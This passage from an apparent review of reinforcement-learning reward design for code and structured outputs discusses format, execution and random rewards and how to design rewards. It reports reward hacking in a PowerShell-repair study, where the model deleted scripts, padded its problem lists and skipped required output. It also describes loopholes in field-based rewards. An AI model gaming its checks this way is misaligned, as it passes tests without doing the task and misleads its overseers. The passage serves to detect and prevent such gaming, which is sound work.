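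Most of the changes are small, and Ouyang and colleagues used a single random seed. When they trained Qwen2.5-Coder on easier problems, the format reward raised its HumanEval score from 88.4% to 91.5%, the same score it reached with the execution reward on the hard ones. Much of the gain probably had little to do with what was rewarded, since it is hard to believe that producing extractable code taught the model as much as passing tests.

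The diffusion models reacted more strongly, especially DiffuCoder. Its HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 49.4% with the syntax reward and to 47.6% with the format and execution rewards together. Introducing the format, syntax, static checking and execution rewards one after another brought it back to 64.6%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that diffusion models can't respond to a reward by writing longer answers, so the reward acts on individual tokens instead.

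However, the two kinds of model also differed in their training. The autoregressive models could write up to 2,048 tokens and the diffusion models only 256. Training rescaled the rewards only for the autoregressive models and allowed larger changes in probability for the diffusion models. The comparison therefore can't show that the architecture caused the difference.

### Deleting the faults

In *Lightweight Yet Secure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to repair scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering Windows computers. The model lists each security problem with its line number and then writes a corrected script. A program called PSScriptAnalyzer checks the result against a set of rules.

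In early versions of the reward, the model could score well by deleting most or all of the script, because an empty script breaks no rules. When the reward counted how many real problems the model included in its list of problems, the model listed long ranges of lines, such as 1 to 1,300, with the same text for each. When the penalty for errors in the list was too small, the model skipped the list.

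Zhang and colleagues changed the reward several times in response:

1. Output without both parts, or with an invalid list, loses 20 points.
2. A missing script, or one that doesn't parse, loses 10 points.
3. The list earns up to 20 points for its F1 score, which counts false alarms as well as missed problems. Each entry must have the right line number and similar text, and repeated entries lose points.
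4. The script earns up to 10 points, with deductions for remaining problems. This part also considers how similar the script is to a reference repair, which makes large deletions costly.

They report fewer wholesale deletions after these changes but don't give a count. The share of successful repairs rose from 77.6% after SFT to 86.6% after reinforcement learning. But a repair counts as successful if PSScriptAnalyzer finds no serious problems, so a deletion can also count, and only reading or running the scripts would show which ones were really repaired.

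The similarity term probably works because most good repairs change just a line or two. It does less to prevent small deletions. If a reference repair has 100 lines and the model deletes two of them, a score based on matching lines is still 2 × 98 / (100 + 98) = 0.99.

The model may have learned this behaviour partly from the SFT data, before reinforcement learning began. GPT-4o wrote the repairs for that data, and when Zhang and colleagues inspected 50 of them, two were empty scripts that had passed the checker.

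### Does the reward's content matter?

Training a model on its own outputs can change it even when the reward contains no information. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning may mainly make likely tokens more likely, which they called the peakiness effect. They found that giving every translation a reward of 1 improved quality about as much as rewarding translations based on their quality.

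*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) could not reproduce that gain. Training with a constant reward made its models put more probability on their most likely tokens and made their translations worse. With one-tenth the learning rate, the average gain was only 0.09 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations.

Standard GRPO would learn nothing from a constant reward, but a random reward does produce updates. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a coin toss to decide whether to reward each answer Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to its training problems. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1.

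The same uninformative rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often works through maths problems by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were correct 61% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. After training with random or other uninformative rewards, the share of Qwen's answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

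In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Clipping can therefore favour outputs the model is already likely to produce.

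Others have proposed different explanations:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.
- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also suspects memorisation, and proposes that these rewards prompt Qwen to retrieve stored answers.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is the whole story. It emphasises model strength, since a model that is usually right has fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

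*Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection, that low starting scores made the gains in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, look too large. They compare those scores with official or standardised results.

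Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, largely avoided contamination by testing on synthetic arithmetic problems. They trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. In the version saved at the end of the main phase, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. In a version saved shortly after the start of the next phase, which used more maths and other specialised data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. Half of the eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%.

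These gains were erratic across twelve saved versions from the later phase. The average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three versions. The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The training seems to have brought out a way of answering that the model already had.

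### Is there such a control for structured outputs?

The closest control is another experiment by Mao and colleagues, on short Python problems. Gains from random and correct rewards first appeared at the same stage of OLMo-2's training. Random rewards can therefore produce gains on code too, but these problems test algorithms more than exact names and numbers.

None of the comparisons described earlier for charts, CAD, tool calls or data extraction includes a random reward. Many of them also start from Qwen models, where Shao and colleagues found the largest gains from random rewards. Some of the reported improvement could therefore come from behaviors that almost any reward would strengthen.

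It is unlikely to explain everything. In He and colleagues' chart experiment, the full reward led to a low-level score 17 points higher than a reward for format and execution alone did. Similarly, each score in *MM-ReCoder* fell when its own reward was missing.

A random reward also can't teach a model which hole diameter is right, because it raises the probability of 22 as often as it lowers it. It might still help indirectly, for example by making the model work out dimensions before writing them.

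A developer could test this by shuffling the scores among the eight outputs for each prompt. The model would get the same set of advantages, but they would no longer depend on the outputs' quality. Any remaining gain would not come from the reward's content. Mao and colleagues' results were erratic, so both the normal and the shuffled training are probably worth repeating several times.

### Designing a reward for values

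The evidence supports gating the reward on execution, so that a program that fails to run earns nothing for its other qualities. Ma and colleagues' first-stage reward was the text score plus 0.5 if the script ran. A script that crashed could therefore earn 1.0 with a perfect text score, more than the 0.9 for a working script with a text score of 0.4. Masud and colleagues warn against weighted sums in which other scores can make up for failed execution.

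A reward that depends on valid output works only if the model can already produce valid output. When Zhang and colleagues skipped SFT, the average reward soon fell to the penalty for badly formed output and stayed there. Validity also can't be the only thing rewarded, since He and colleagues' model learned to write working code that drew the wrong charts.

Scoring each field separately gives the model feedback on what it got wrong, as with the three argument rewards for tool calls. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in a model that writes down a chart's type and a table of its data before answering questions about it. With rewards only for the final answer, format and length, the model's average accuracy on six tests was 49.3%, compared with 48.6% for the untrained model with the same kind of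 prompt and 61.5% after SFT. Adding rewards for the chart type and for each table heading and cell raised accuracy to 61.1%. A further reward for reasoning similar to the reference raised it to 65.2%.

An exact-match reward gives a model no credit for getting closer to a value it can't read exactly, such as a bar's height. In the same study, the reward for table cells required an exact match, while the reward for answers accepted numbers within 5%. On EvoChart, a set of irregular real-world charts, the table error was 0.99 before training, 1.28 after SFT and 1.22 with the full reward, on a scale where 2 means everything is wrong. But the share of numbers in the reasoning that were not within 5% of any true value fell from 31% to 26% after SFT and 18% with the full reward. So the model seems to have become better at approximate readings but not at exact ones. The table error may also have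 risen because the trained model arranged its tables differently, which would count as errors.

A sensible rule is to require an exact match when the prompt states the value, and to give partial credit that shrinks as the error grows when the model has to estimate it. The tolerance should depend on the use, since 5% suits a bar chart but is far too loose for a bearing hole.

Finally, developers should check that a model can't raise its reward by leaving something out. Suppose a record has 20 fields, and the reward is the share of filled-in fields that are correct. A model that fills in only the five easiest fields, all correctly, gets 100%, while one that fills in all 20 and gets 17 right gets 85%. Dividing the number of correct fields by 20 in both cases changes the scores to 25% and 85%.

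Before training, a developer can run the reward on a few deliberately bad outputs:

- an empty script or record
- a correct output with one required value deleted
- a list padded with every plausible value
- a correct value in the wrong field

If any of these scores higher than an honest attempt with one wrong value, the model may well find the same loophole. Some loopholes will appear only during training. Zhang and colleagues found theirs by reading outputs from intermediate versions of the model and stopping the run whenever the scores changed suspiciously.
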